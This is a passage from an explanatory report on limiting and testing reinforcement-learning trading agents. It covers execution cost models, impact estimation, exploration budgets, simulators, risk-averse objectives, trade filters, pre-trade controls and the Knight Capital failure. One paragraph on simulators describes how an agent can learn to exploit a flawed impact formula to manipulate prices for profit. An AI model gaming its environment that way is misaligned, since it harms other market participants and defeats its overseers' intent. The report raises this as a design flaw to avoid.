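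Another approach is to make the filter more permissive without making it less safe. A perfect filter would block only actions after which no policy could prevent a failure. The best safe policy never takes such an action, so the agent could still learn that policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* is based on this idea, but its experiments had to approximate the perfect filter with neural networks trained in a simulator.

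SOOPER's optimism about uncertain places keeps its safe set growing while the agent works on the task. A capable prior policy also helps. In one simulated test, the agent had to find a goal half the original size. It stayed within its safety limit both with a backup policy that simply braked and with one that had learned to reach the larger goal, but it learned much faster with the second.

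## Estimating what an order will cost before sending it

Safe sets and barrier functions rely on physical limits, such as how hard a robot can brake. Markets have few such limits, so a trading agent has to estimate an order's effects from records of past trades. Researchers have studied the order's cost more than any other effect.

In trade execution, someone such as a fund manager decides what to sell, for example 100,000 shares, and the agent decides only when and how to sell them. Selling them all at once uses up the waiting buy orders and pushes the price down. Selling them over a day moves the price less, but the price may fall for unrelated reasons while the agent still holds most of the shares.

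### Selling fast or slowly

Traders measure the cost of a sale by its implementation shortfall, the difference between what the shares were worth when the manager decided to sell and what the sale brought in. If 100,000 shares were worth $50 each at the time of the decision and the sale brought in $4,990,000, the shortfall is $10,000, or 20 basis points (hundredths of a percent).

Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, set out the standard model of this choice. They divided price impact into two kinds. Temporary impact is the discount a seller has to offer to find enough buyers quickly. It lowers the price of the shares sold at that moment and then disappears. Permanent impact lasts at least until the end of the sale, because other traders notice the selling and lower their own prices. It reduces the value of every share the agent still holds.

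Because the price also moves at random, nobody knows the shortfall in advance. Almgren and Chriss choose the schedule that minimises

expected cost + λ × variance of the cost,

where λ expresses how much the trader dislikes uncertainty.

Suppose an agent has five hourly chances to sell 100,000 shares. Every 10,000 shares sold at one time lower the price of that sale by 1 cent, with no permanent impact. The price also moves randomly by about 20 cents an hour. The table compares three schedules. A lower score is better.

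| Thousands of shares per sale | Expected cost | Standard deviation | Score, λ = 0.000001 | Score, λ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | $2,000 | $21,900 | 2,480 | 6,800 |
| 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | $2,250 | $17,500 | 2,556 | 5,310 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | $10,000 | $0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A trader with the lower λ should sell evenly, and one with the higher λ should start faster. Starting faster costs $250 more but cuts the standard deviation by a fifth. Almgren and Chriss proved that a small departure from even selling typically reduces the variance by much more than it raises the cost. They also found that in a model with no penalty for risk, the best plan is to sell every stock at the same steady pace, whether or not the stock is easy to trade.

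Variance has a drawback as a measure of risk, because it counts a lucky rise in the price as heavily as a fall, whereas CVaR would count only the bad outcomes. The model also fixes the whole schedule before trading starts, so it would keep selling through an event like the 2010 flash crash. Almgren and Chriss acknowledged that unexpected events could disrupt any schedule, and advised traders to watch the market and react quickly.

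### The square-root rule

Before using the model, a trader needs to know how far an order will move the price. A common estimate is

impact ≈ Y × σ × √(Q / V),

where Q is the size of the whole order, V is the number of shares that normally change hands in a day, and σ is the daily volatility, the typical size of a day's price move. Y is a number, often near 1, that has to be estimated from data.

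Suppose a $50 share has a daily volatility of 2% and a daily volume of 10 million shares, and Y is 1. An order to buy 100,000 shares is 1% of the daily volume. The square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so the price moves by 0.1 times the volatility, which is 0.2%, or $0.10 a share, and the order costs $10,000. An order 25 times as large, for 2.5 million shares, moves the price by 1%, or $0.50 a share, and costs $1.25 million, which is 125 times as much.

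These totals apply the full impact to every share, although the first shares trade before the price has moved far. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) notes that the price also follows a square-root curve while a large order is in progress. On such a curve, the average impact per share is two-thirds of the final impact, which lowers the two totals to about $6,700 and $830,000.

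A gate can use the rule to limit order size. If the owner accepts an impact of at most 30 basis points, the largest permitted order in this stock is 225,000 shares, assuming Y = 1. If Y is really 1.5, an order of that size moves the price by 45 basis points, and the limit should have been 100,000 shares. On a day when volatility doubles to 4%, the limit for Y = 1 drops to about 56,000 shares. A gate still using last month's volatility would allow orders up to about four times that limit.

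The rule contains no term for speed, so it helps an agent decide how much to trade but not how to spread the trades over the day.

### How well the rule holds

Testing the rule requires knowing which trades belong to the same large order, which public records do not show. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used nearly eight years of Tokyo Stock Exchange data that identified the trading account behind every order. They treated a trader's successive market orders in the same direction as one large order. They then estimated the power of Q that best fitted each heavily traded stock, which would be 0.5 under a square-root rule.

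The exponent averaged 0.489 over 2,299 measurements, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Sato and Kanazawa then simulated prices that followed an exact square root, which has an exponent of 0.5, and measured them the same way. The average was again 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062, so limited data explains nearly all of the deviation from 0.5. The average exponent for 1,293 individual traders was 0.493.

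Y was much less uniform, averaging 0.84 across stocks and 1.50 across traders. A trader whose Y is 1.50 but who plans with 0.84 will underestimate the cost by 44%.

More limited evidence from the United States also supports the square-root law. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) reconstructed large orders in Apple shares from anonymous trades and found that a square root fitted their price impact better than a straight line or a logarithm. The estimated coefficient Y was 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias, so the choice of method alone changes the predicted cost by a factor of two.

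An earlier study, *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact* (Almgren, Thum and colleagues, 2005), rejected the square root for temporary impact. It analysed 29,509 orders that Citigroup had carried out in large US stocks and found that temporary impact grew with the 3/5 power of the trading rate. Trading 25 times as fast would then multiply the temporary impact per share by 6.9, compared with 5 under a square root.

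That difference matters most for very large orders, where there is the least data. Three-quarters of the Citigroup orders were no larger than 1.4% of a day's volume, and Almgren and colleagues did not claim their model was reliable for orders above a few per cent. The example order of 2.5 million shares is 25% of a day's volume.

There is also no agreed theory of when the rule should fail. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) reports no consensus on why it holds. One proposed explanation, by Bonart, assumes that an order's average impact is about as large as the random price variation caused by trading. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* argues that the two can be completely different and gives a model in which they are. Without a theory, traders have to rely on the rule's past accuracy, which is weak evidence of how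 it will perform in market conditions that nobody has measured.

### Why estimating impact requires trading

An order's impact on the price is hard to measure because prices move for many other reasons. The average Citigroup order cost 4 basis points. A quarter of the orders cost more than 19, and another quarter gained more than 11 because the price happened to move in the trader's favor. The largest cost was 355 and the largest gain was 374. If the costs followed a bell curve with the same quartiles, measuring the average with a standard error of 1 basis point would take about 500 orders. Extreme results are more common than a bell curve predicts, so the true number is higher.

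Traders can get some of this information without sending any orders. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* (2025) groups anonymous trades into artificial large orders and finds that these orders give a realistic estimate of impact if the grouping method suits the market. But the result describes a typical trader, and individual traders can have a very different Y, as the Tokyo data show.

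A firm's own records also have a weakness because the firm did not choose its trades at random. If it buys when it expects the price to rise, part of the later rise would have happened anyway, and the estimate of its impact will be too high. The estimate can also be too low. Neuman, Stockinger and Zhang (2023), in *An Offline Learning Approach to Propagator Models*, cite studies of shares entering or leaving a stock index, in which estimates of temporary impact after 2008 were often negative. They suspect that the rising market of the 2010s distorted these estimates.

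Deliberately varying some orders, independently of any forecast, helps separate their effect on the price from other causes of price changes. This is a form of exploration, because it means trading in ways that look worse than the best known schedule.

### CTRACE: learning impact while trading

Park and Van Roy (2012), in *Adaptive Execution*, designed an algorithm called CTRACE that estimates impact as it trades. The journal version appeared in 2015. CTRACE is meant for a trader who already has signals that partly predict the price, and who decides every few minutes how much to buy or sell. It models the price as

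price change = predicted change + a × order + change in fading impact + noise.

The coefficient a is the permanent impact per share. Fading impact comes from recent orders and shrinks by a fixed proportion each period, as other traders conclude that those orders carried no news and trade against the move. Suppose a buy order for 1,000 shares has a permanent impact of 0.4 cents and a fading impact of 1 cent that halves every period. The price rises by 1.4 cents, falls by 0.5 cents and then by 0.25, and eventually settles 0.4 cents above where it began.

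The trader can learn how the signals affect the price by watching the market, but can learn the impact coefficients only by trading. Park and Van Roy point out that a trader that re-estimates these coefficients after every trade, and acts as if the latest estimates were correct, may take a long time to discover that it has overestimated the impact. The overestimate makes it send smaller orders, which barely move the price compared with the noise. The simulated traders that gave up large orders after a few unlucky losses had a similar problem.

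CTRACE avoids it in two ways. It pulls the estimates towards zero, and it ignores new estimates until the data are informative enough. Both are easy to follow when there is only one coefficient to learn. The estimate is then

sum of (order × price change) / (κ + sum of squared orders),

where the price changes exclude the part that the signals predicted, and κ sets the strength of the pull. Suppose the trader has bought 1, 2 and 3 thousand shares, and the price rose by 1.5, 3 and 4.5 cents. The top line is 21 and the squared orders add up to 14. With κ = 0 the estimate is 1.5 cents per thousand shares, and with κ = 7 it is 1.0. A lower estimate makes the trader send larger orders, which reveal more about the true impact.

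The trader adopts a new estimate only if the average squared order so far is above a threshold. With a threshold of 4, the three orders pass, since their average is 14/3, or about 4.7. If the next order is for only 500 shares, the average drops to 3.6, and the trader keeps the old estimate. When there are several coefficients, CTRACE applies the test to the combination of them that is least well estimated from the data. It also waits a minimum time between updates.

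CTRACE therefore tends to underestimate harm, whereas the conservative safety critics used for robots tend to overestimate it. Underestimation is tolerable when the penalty is a few extra cents a share. Park and Van Roy limit the underestimation by assuming a known minimum for the total impact, so the estimate can never reach zero, and their objective also penalises large holdings. But CTRACE has no fixed cap on a single order, so a firm using it would need a separate order limit.

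### What the CTRACE results mean

Park and Van Roy measured performance by regret, the risk-adjusted profit that the trader loses by not knowing the true coefficients from the start. They proved that CTRACE's expected regret after T periods grows no faster than (log T)². As T rises from a thousand to a million, this bound grows about fourfold, while the √T bound for an earlier algorithm by Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári grows about 32-fold.

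The bound shows that mistakes become rare in the long run. It applies to the expected loss, so an unlucky trader could lose more, and its constants may be too large for it to be useful over a few weeks.

The simulations are more informative about the short run. Park and Van Roy ran 600 simulations of about 38 trading days each, with an order every five minutes. They compared CTRACE with the method that re-estimates after every trade and with Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári's optimistic algorithm, which acts on the most profitable coefficients still consistent with the data. CTRACE had significantly lower regret than both. The optimistic algorithm did worst because it explored too much, even though ordinary trading on the signals already moved the market often enough to reveal most of what the trader needed to know.

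After about 32 days, the squared error in CTRACE's orders averaged less than 3% of the squared size of the ideal orders, so the typical error could be as large as 17% of the ideal order size.

The simulated market favoured CTRACE because prices obeyed the linear model it assumes, the coefficients never changed, and the trader knew how quickly each kind of impact would fade. Park and Van Roy also chose each algorithm's settings, including κ, by comparing simulated profits. A firm learning in a live market could not try every setting first. A linear model also conflicts with the square-root rule. If a trader measures an impact of 10 cents on orders of 100,000 shares, the linear model predicts $2.50 for an order of 2.5 million, five times the figure from the square-root rule. CTRACE's estimates are therefore most useful for orders of about the size it has already tried.

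### Learning pessimistically from old trades

Neuman and colleagues argue that learning by live trading is very expensive, because each new observation may require trading on a poor schedule. They start from recorded trades and would leave only the fine-tuning to live trading. *Statistical Learning with Sublinear Regret of Propagator Models* (2023) instead describes a method that learns price impact in phases during live trading, and proves that the average regret shrinks.

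A propagator is a table that describes price impact by listing how much an order at one time still affects the price at each later time. If the day has 78 five-minute intervals, the table has 3,081 entries to estimate, or 78 if impact depends only on how long ago the order was placed.

An agent that uses an estimated table to choose the schedule with the lowest predicted cost will tend to choose one whose cost was underestimated. Suppose ten schedules would each cost 10 basis points, and the predictions are off by a few points in either direction. One may have a predicted cost of 6, and the agent will choose it because of that error. The more schedules the agent can choose from, the more likely it is that at least one has a badly underestimated cost.

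Neuman and colleagues therefore minimise

predicted cost + penalty for unfamiliarity.

The penalty is larger for schedules that differ from those in the records. If a familiar schedule has a predicted cost of 10 and a penalty of 1, and an unfamiliar one has a predicted cost of 8 and a penalty of 4, the agent picks the familiar one because its total is 11 rather than 12. The agent applies this check to the whole schedule before sending the first order.

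They prove that, with high probability, the chosen schedule costs no more than any alternative plus twice that alternative's expected penalty. In the example, the familiar schedule could cost at most 8 points more than the unfamiliar one. If the records are varied enough, this margin shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so a hundred times as much data makes it about ten times smaller.

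In a test on a simulated year of trading, they estimated the full table and calculated the true cost of three schedules:

| Schedule | Cost |
|---|---|
| Best possible, using the true impact | 4,500 |
| Pessimistic, using the estimated impact | 4,537 |
| Lowest predicted cost, using the estimated impact | 5,217 |

Trusting the estimate cost 16% more than the ideal, while the pessimistic schedule cost less than 1% more. When Neuman and colleagues estimated only the 78 values, the estimates were accurate enough that both approaches came close to the ideal. Pessimism thus mainly protects against poor data, which is useful because a real trader cannot check how accurate the estimates are. The test used a single simulated market whose prices followed the assumed model, so the size of the saving may not carry over to real trading.

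The full table was hard to estimate because the recorded traders had varied their speed too little. When the researchers made the recorded trading speeds more random, the same method recovered the true impact accurately. A pessimistic agent cannot add that variety because it stays close to what earlier traders did.

### A budget for experiments

A firm can add variety at a known cost by setting an exploration budget, measured against a baseline schedule it already trusts, such as selling evenly over the day. The firm decides how much more than the baseline it is willing to spend in total, and the agent may experiment until the budget runs out.

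Suppose the baseline costs 10 basis points per order and the firm plans 1,000 orders of equal value, for a total of 10,000 basis points. If the firm allows 5% extra, its budget is 500 basis points, which covers 20 trials that might each cost 25 basis points more than the baseline. If each order is worth $5 million, a basis point is $500 and the whole budget is $250,000.

A stricter version applies the limit throughout the period:

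cost of all orders so far ≤ 1.05 × what the baseline would have cost so far.

After 100 orders, the agent has earned an allowance of 50, enough for two trials. This stops it from spending the entire budget in the first week, when it has the least data.

The figure of 25 basis points extra per trial has to be pessimistic. If the trials cost 40 extra on average, 20 of them use 800 basis points, and the firm overspends by 60%. The agent also never observes what the baseline would have cost on the orders it used for trials, so it has to estimate that cost from other orders. Since the budget limits only the total, one disastrous trial could use all of it unless each order also has its own limit.

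The agent may not learn much from 20 trials. If individual costs vary as widely as Citigroup's did, the average of 20 trials has a standard error of about 5 basis points, half the baseline's cost. The agent could not tell a new schedule that saves 2 basis points from one that loses 2. Limiting the extra cost to 5 basis points per trial allows 100 trials and lowers the standard error to about 2.2 basis points. However, these milder trials are closer to the baseline, so the differences the agent has to detect are also smaller.

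A budget is therefore best spent on a few questions that remain open after replaying recorded data and trading in a simulator, which are both cheaper.

### Practising on recorded markets

In market replay, the agent trades against a recording of a real day. Suppose the recording shows buyers for 3,000 shares at $50.00, 4,000 at $49.99 and 3,000 at $49.98. An agent that sells 10,000 shares gets $49.99 on average, so the replay can include the cost of using up the waiting orders. But the next moment of the recording shows what happened that day without the agent's sale. If the same buyers were still waiting, the agent can sell to them again.

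In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, Cheridito and Weiss (2025) distinguish direct impact, which comes from using up waiting orders, from indirect impact, which comes from other traders changing their behaviour. Detailed order-book data can account for direct impact but not for indirect impact, however many days the data cover.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimum Order Execution*, Zakaria, Krauss and colleagues (2026) trained agents to sell a holding over the 390 minutes of a US trading day. They tested the agents on 22 stocks and two funds, including during the Covid period and the market stress of 2022. The agents did better on both return and risk than TWAP, a standard schedule that sells evenly over time, and VWAP, another standard schedule that sells in proportion to the market's trading volume.

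Zakaria and colleagues model each sale as taking place at the recorded price and assume that it is much smaller than the rest of the market's trading. The agent's impact on the market appears only as a reward penalty that grows with the square of the amount sold. The good results are therefore evidence that the agents learned to time small sales, but they do not show what would happen if an agent sold a large holding quickly during a crash, when the assumption about sale size is most likely to fail.

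*TT-DAC-PS* (Zaznov, Badii and colleagues, 2026) adds a formula for price impact to recorded data. The agent sells shares in ten US companies at prices based on real order books, lowered by the temporary and permanent impact from the Almgren-Chriss model. It explores by adding random noise to its order sizes, and the program adjusts the noise within fixed bounds according to how much recent rewards have varied. Even with the noise, no order can exceed a cap on the agent's share of the market's volume at each step.

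The agent also trains two critics and uses the more pessimistic of their estimates. It had a lower average shortfall than TWAP, VWAP, the Almgren-Chriss schedule and three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, all under the same constraints. But in training, the formula alone determines how the agent's orders move the price. If the real impact is twice as large, the agent has learned to trade too fast, and more training on the same data will not correct the error.

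A badly chosen formula can teach an agent to manipulate the market. Suppose a simulator applies the square-root rule to every order separately and makes the impact permanent. An agent that buys 100 units one at a time pushes the price up by 1 each time and pays an average of 50.5 above the starting price. If it then sells all 100 in a single order, the price falls by only √100 = 10, so the agent sells at 90 above the starting price and makes a large profit purely from its own effect on the price. The simulator's mistake is to apply the rule to each piece of a large order, when the rule describes the order as a whole. As Park and Van Roy note, earlier theory shows that permanent impact has to be linear to rule out such profits. This is one reason so many models make it linear despite the evidence for a square root.

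### Simulators that react, and live trials

Cheridito and Weiss trained their agent in a simulated market with other traders. Some send random orders, others trade on imbalances between waiting buy and sell orders, and one is trying to buy or sell a large position of its own. If the agent places a large sell order in the book, the traders who watch for imbalances can react before the agent has sold anything.

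At each step, the agent decides how many of its remaining shares to sell immediately, offer in limit orders at several prices, or hold back. With five units left, it might sell two immediately and offer the other three at three different prices. At the end of the period, it sells whatever remains with a market order. The agent earned more than either of two simple strategies, one that offers everything at the best selling price at the start and one that offers equal amounts at regular intervals.

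A simulator of this kind can show an agent that other traders respond to a visible order. But the researchers wrote the rules for those traders, so the size of the response is an assumption. Real traders may react more strongly, or learn to recognise the agent's habits.

One way to prepare for this is to train against an opponent. In *Reinforcement learning challenges in the real-world*, RBC Borealis, the research lab of the Canadian bank RBC, describes its test of this approach. The test used ABIDES, an open-source market simulator, in which one program replayed recorded orders alongside agents that learn. The researchers trained one trading agent together with an adversary that tried to lower its profits and make them more erratic, and another without an adversary. They scored both by the Sharpe ratio, which divides profit by its variability.

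When the adversary was present in the final test, the agent that had trained with it scored 0.93 and the agent that had trained without it scored 0.53. This comparison favors the first agent because the adversary was new only to the second. When random traders were added instead, the scores were 1.07 and 0.95, so training with the adversary helped much less against unfamiliar disturbances.

Only a live trial shows how real traders respond, but it is the slowest and most expensive source of data, and its orders affect other people. Small orders keep the cost down, but the agent must then extrapolate to larger ones. The square-root rule can help, although Sato and Kanazawa note that the impact of very small orders should be roughly linear, so a trial can be too small to help predict the impact of a large order. It is sensible to use replay first to find gross errors, then compare several different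 simulators to see which conclusions depend on the assumed reactions, and finally spend the live budget on the points where the simulators disagree.

Firms have disclosed more about estimating impact than about letting agents explore. In 2005, Almgren and colleagues reported that Citigroup was building their results into software for its own trading desks and its clients, and that it kept re-estimating the model as the market changed. That system fitted a formula to past orders and did not explore. Cheridito and Weiss, Zaznov and colleagues, and Zakaria and colleagues all tested their execution agents on simulated or recorded markets. BlackRock employees co-wrote the paper by Zakaria and colleagues, but a test on recorded prices does not show that the company lets such an agent trade.

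## Limits on what a trading agent may do

A firm that lets an agent trade with real money can restrain it through the objective it learns from, a filter that corrects its proposed trades, and checks on every order before it reaches the market. Only the checks that run outside the agent still work if the agent's software fails.

### Penalising risk in the objective

Almgren and Chriss penalised the variance of a sale's total cost, but a trading firm may also care when the losses come. *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-step problem in which the second reward is always 1 minus the first. The total is always 1, so a penalty on its variance treats every policy as equally safe. But a bank that loses $10 million on Monday has to finance the loss even if it is certain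 to win the money back on Tuesday.

Mean-volatility, one of the objectives in *Risk-averse policy optimization via risk-neutral policy optimization* (Bisi, Santambrogio and colleagues, 2022), penalises rewards that vary from step to step. With a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the agent maximises

expected total reward − β × expected sum of (reward at each step − average reward)².

The average reward is the expected total divided by the number of steps, and β sets how strongly the agent avoids variation.

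Suppose an agent has four steps to sell a holding of shares. Selling everything at once costs $4,000 in price impact, while selling a quarter at each step costs $250 per sale. Random price moves change the value of the full holding by about $2,000 a step and affect only unsold shares. The table is in thousands of dollars.

| | Sell everything at once | Sell a quarter at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward at each step | −4, 0, 0, 0 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
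| Expected total | −4 | −1 |
| Mean-volatility penalty | 12β | 3.5β |
| Penalty for uncertainty alone | 0 | 3.5β |

Selling everything at once removes all uncertainty, but it gets the larger mean-volatility penalty because the whole loss falls in the first step. Selling evenly over time therefore scores higher at every value of β, so increasing the agent's risk aversion never makes it sell everything at once. Cacciamani and colleagues found that a preference for even profits suits hedging, where good policies tend to earn similar amounts at each step. This preference is misleading in a sale with a deadline, because the agent holds the most shares at the start and expected losses are larger then.

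Their remedy is to compare each reward with the expected reward for that step, which leaves only the penalty for uncertainty. In the example, the agent then sells at once if β is above 0.86. They tested both objectives on a simulated sale of one million shares over five days, using Almgren and Chriss's original market figures. Under mean-volatility, the agent never sold everything at once, however high its risk aversion. As risk aversion increased under the new objective, the agent went from selling at an even rate to selling everything immediately.

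The new objective still penalises uncertainty rather than harm. In a second test, an agent moving around a grid lost 1 point for each step and 35 for hitting an obstacle, and earned 35 for reaching the goal. The most risk-averse agents headed straight for an obstacle. Avoiding obstacles for the full 35 steps would also have lost them 35 points, with some chance of a worse result, so crashing was the more certain outcome. A trading agent with the same objective might accept a large certain loss to avoid a smaller uncertain one.

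An agent can also learn to reduce the CVaR of its total cost. Bisi and colleagues do this with ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms. For a CVaR at 10%, the program finds the cost that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, then charges each run ten times its excess over that boundary. With a boundary of $100,000, a run that costs $130,000 is charged $300,000, and a run that costs $80,000 is charged nothing. The agent also has to observe its losses so far, because a trade that is harmless after a good morning may push the total over the boundary after a bad one. Cacciamani and colleagues object that such methods apply the whole charge at the end of the run, so the agent gets no rewards along the way to learn from.

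### A penalty on drawdown

Drawdown is the fall from a portfolio's highest value so far, so a portfolio that has risen to $110 and dropped to $99 has a drawdown of 10%. *PPO-HRAP* (Duong and Huynh, 2026) trains an agent to trade SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. The agent's daily reward is the portfolio's return minus penalties for increases in drawdown, for trading, and for departing from a fixed rule. The rule sets a position from recent price trends and the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, and supplies 60% of every position the agent takes.

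In a test on prices from 2020 to 2022, the agent's largest drawdown was 18.5%, compared with 34.1% for simply holding the fund, and it returned 27.6%, against 17.6%. The drawdown penalty probably contributed little to these results. At normal volatility, when a fall adds 10 percentage points of drawdown, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.005, while the loss itself lowers it by about 0.105. The fixed rule is a more likely cause because it cuts the position when volatility rises, but Duong and Huynh did not compare their agent with the rule alone.

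A simpler agent, with a constant drawdown penalty and no fixed rule, had a drawdown of 9.5% in the main test but averaged 35.5% over five repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The paper lists the same random seed for the main test and one of the repeats, yet with that average and spread, none of the five could have had a drawdown of 9.5%. An agent with no risk penalty had a drawdown of 34.1% in the main test and averaged 4.7% in the repeats. These discrepancies make it hard to tell how well either agent controls drawdown.

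Any penalty in the objective affects the agent only through training. The trained agent may still propose a ruinous order in a market unlike the one it learned in, and nothing in the objective will block that order.

### Tail-Safe: the nearest permitted trade

*Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) combines a risk-averse objective with a check on every trade. Hedging means trading to offset the risk of positions already held. For example, a bank that will lose money on options it has sold if the S&P 500 rises can buy index futures, which gain when the index rises. Zhang's agent hedges with instruments tied to the S&P 500 and the VIX. It trains on CVaR, the average result across the worst outcomes, starting with the worst 10% and narrowing to the worst 2.5%.

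At each step, the policy proposes a trade and a small quadratic program looks for the closest permitted one. A quadratic program minimises a squared distance, plus simpler terms such as trading costs, subject to constraints. The constraints here are:

- **Business limits.** Limits on borrowing, short selling and drawdown work like the control barrier functions used for robots, so the margin to each limit may shrink only gradually.
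- **Exposure.** After the trade, the portfolio's risk must lie within a band around a target.
- **Size and change.** Each trade has a maximum size and may differ from the previous trade by only a set amount.
- **Direction.** The trade must agree with every one of several signals, such as how the portfolio's value responds to prices.

Suppose the agent's exposure is 70 futures contracts above its target and the band allows a difference of 15 in either direction. The agent then has to sell between 55 and 85 contracts. It sold 20 at the previous step, and consecutive trades may differ by at most 40, so it can sell no more than 60. If we ignore trading costs, the filter reduces a proposed sale of 80 contracts to 60.

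If the exposure were 90 above target, the agent would have to sell at least 75, and no trade could satisfy both limits. Zhang's system would then penalise the agent and log the event, but it would no longer guarantee that the limits hold.

The filter can also keep the agent from stopping. After a sale of 60 contracts, the limit on change requires the next trade to be a sale of at least 20. The direction check also rules out a trade of zero if the designers require positive agreement with the signals. A firm therefore needs a way to bypass the filter and halt the agent.

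### What a synthetic market leaves unproved

Zhang tested the system in an artificial market that generates a consistent set of option prices, derives share prices and the VIX from them, and executes the agent's trades in ABIDES, the simulator that RBC Borealis also used. The stress tests changed the level and pattern of volatility, its correlation with share prices, the price impact of trades and the time left before options expired. Zhang also ran a baseline that used only the quadratic program on the same price paths.

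The full system had smaller losses than this baseline in the worst 1–3% of outcomes and similar results in the middle of the range. Zhang also removed parts of the system one at a time and reported the direction of each change. Without the CVaR objective, the agent still stayed within its limits but had larger tail losses. Without the direction check and the tighter limits near expiry, drawdowns grew and the program more often failed to find a permitted trade.

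No trade violated the hard limits when the program found one that fully satisfied them. Since the program enforces those limits, this mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

The mathematical guarantee assumes a bound on how far the market can move the portfolio from the model's prediction in one step. Suppose a fund has $10 million of capital and holds $90 million of shares, so its leverage is 9. If the shares fall 5% overnight, its capital drops to $5.5 million and its shares to $85.5 million. Its leverage is then 15.5, which breaks a limit of 10 even though the fund made no trade.

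Zhang acknowledges that the artificial market lacks price jumps, news and lasting changes in market behaviour. It also simplifies how orders queue and includes no traders who try to deceive the agent. Zhang proposes testing on historical data next. That would add real crashes but still not show how other traders respond to the agent.

### Checking an order outside the agent

Pre-trade controls are automatic checks run by separate software between the agent and the market. In the United States, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which covers firms with direct access to an exchange, including those that give customers access. These firms' controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset limits on credit or capital, have an erroneous price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Each firm's chief executive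 must certify the controls every year.

The EU equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, known as RTS 6. It requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. After a set number of repeated executions, a throttle must also disable the trading system until a designated employee turns it back on. The UK has kept its own copy of the regulation.

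Suppose an agent has to buy 20,000 shares. It has bought 12,000 and has orders waiting for another 4,000. By mistake, it now sends an order for 5,000 at up to $50.20 a share, when the lowest selling price is $50. A firm's checks might work as follows:

1. **Price.** The firm blocks buy orders more than 2% above the lowest selling price, or $51. The order passes, but a misplaced decimal point that made the price $502 would have failed.
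2. **Size.** The limits are 10,000 shares and $400,000. The order is worth $251,000 and passes.
3. **Duplication.** Only 4,000 shares remain to be ordered, so the firm blocks the order. The agent sends a corrected one for 4,000 shares.
4. **Capital.** The firm's total limit is $50 million. It holds $48.9 million of shares and has $1 million of orders waiting. The new order would bring the total to $50.1 million, so the firm blocks it.

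A capital check that ignored waiting orders would have counted only $49.1 million and let the order through. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to count every order in their pre-trade limits as soon as they send it.

If the agent keeps sending faulty orders, staff can use the kill switch. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel all their waiting orders immediately, on every market. But the switch does not sell what the firm already holds, so a 2% fall in prices would still cost this firm almost $1 million. Using the switch can also interrupt a hedge. If an agent has bought $10 million of shares and sold only $4 million of futures against them, halting it leaves $6 million unprotected. RTS 6 therefore requires a plan for managing the remaining orders and positions after a shutdown.

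These checks work the same way whether the orders come from a fixed program or a learning agent.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million in one morning of trading. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

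The cause was faulty deployed code, not a learning agent. Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, so Power Peg remained on it.

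When customers' orders reached that server on 1 August, the setting activated Power Peg. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders after the customers' requests had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

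In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones.

| Missing control | Damage that followed |
|---|---|
| A second person to check the installation | Nobody noticed the old code on the eighth server |
| A test of Power Peg after the 2005 change | The function no longer stopped when an order was complete |
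| Alerts that staff had to act on | Staff did not act on 97 automatic emails about the error, sent before the market opened |
| A comparison of orders entering and leaving the router | The router sent millions of orders to fill 212 |
| A capital limit that could block orders | Unwanted positions reached billions of dollars |
| Instructions for disconnecting a faulty system | Staff removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which activated Power Peg there as well |

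The SEC observed that double-checking the installation could have prevented the incident. But that check would catch only installation mistakes, whereas comparing the router's input and output would catch excess orders from many causes.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected it to any automatic block. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an effective block at $2 million could have stopped the orders almost immediately. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool displayed no limits, gave no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

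Knight did have a price check, which capped buy orders at 9.5% above the market price and sell orders at 9.5% below it. It did not apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened. Even if it had applied, it would have allowed any number of orders close to the market price.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to set live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

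### What recent reviews found

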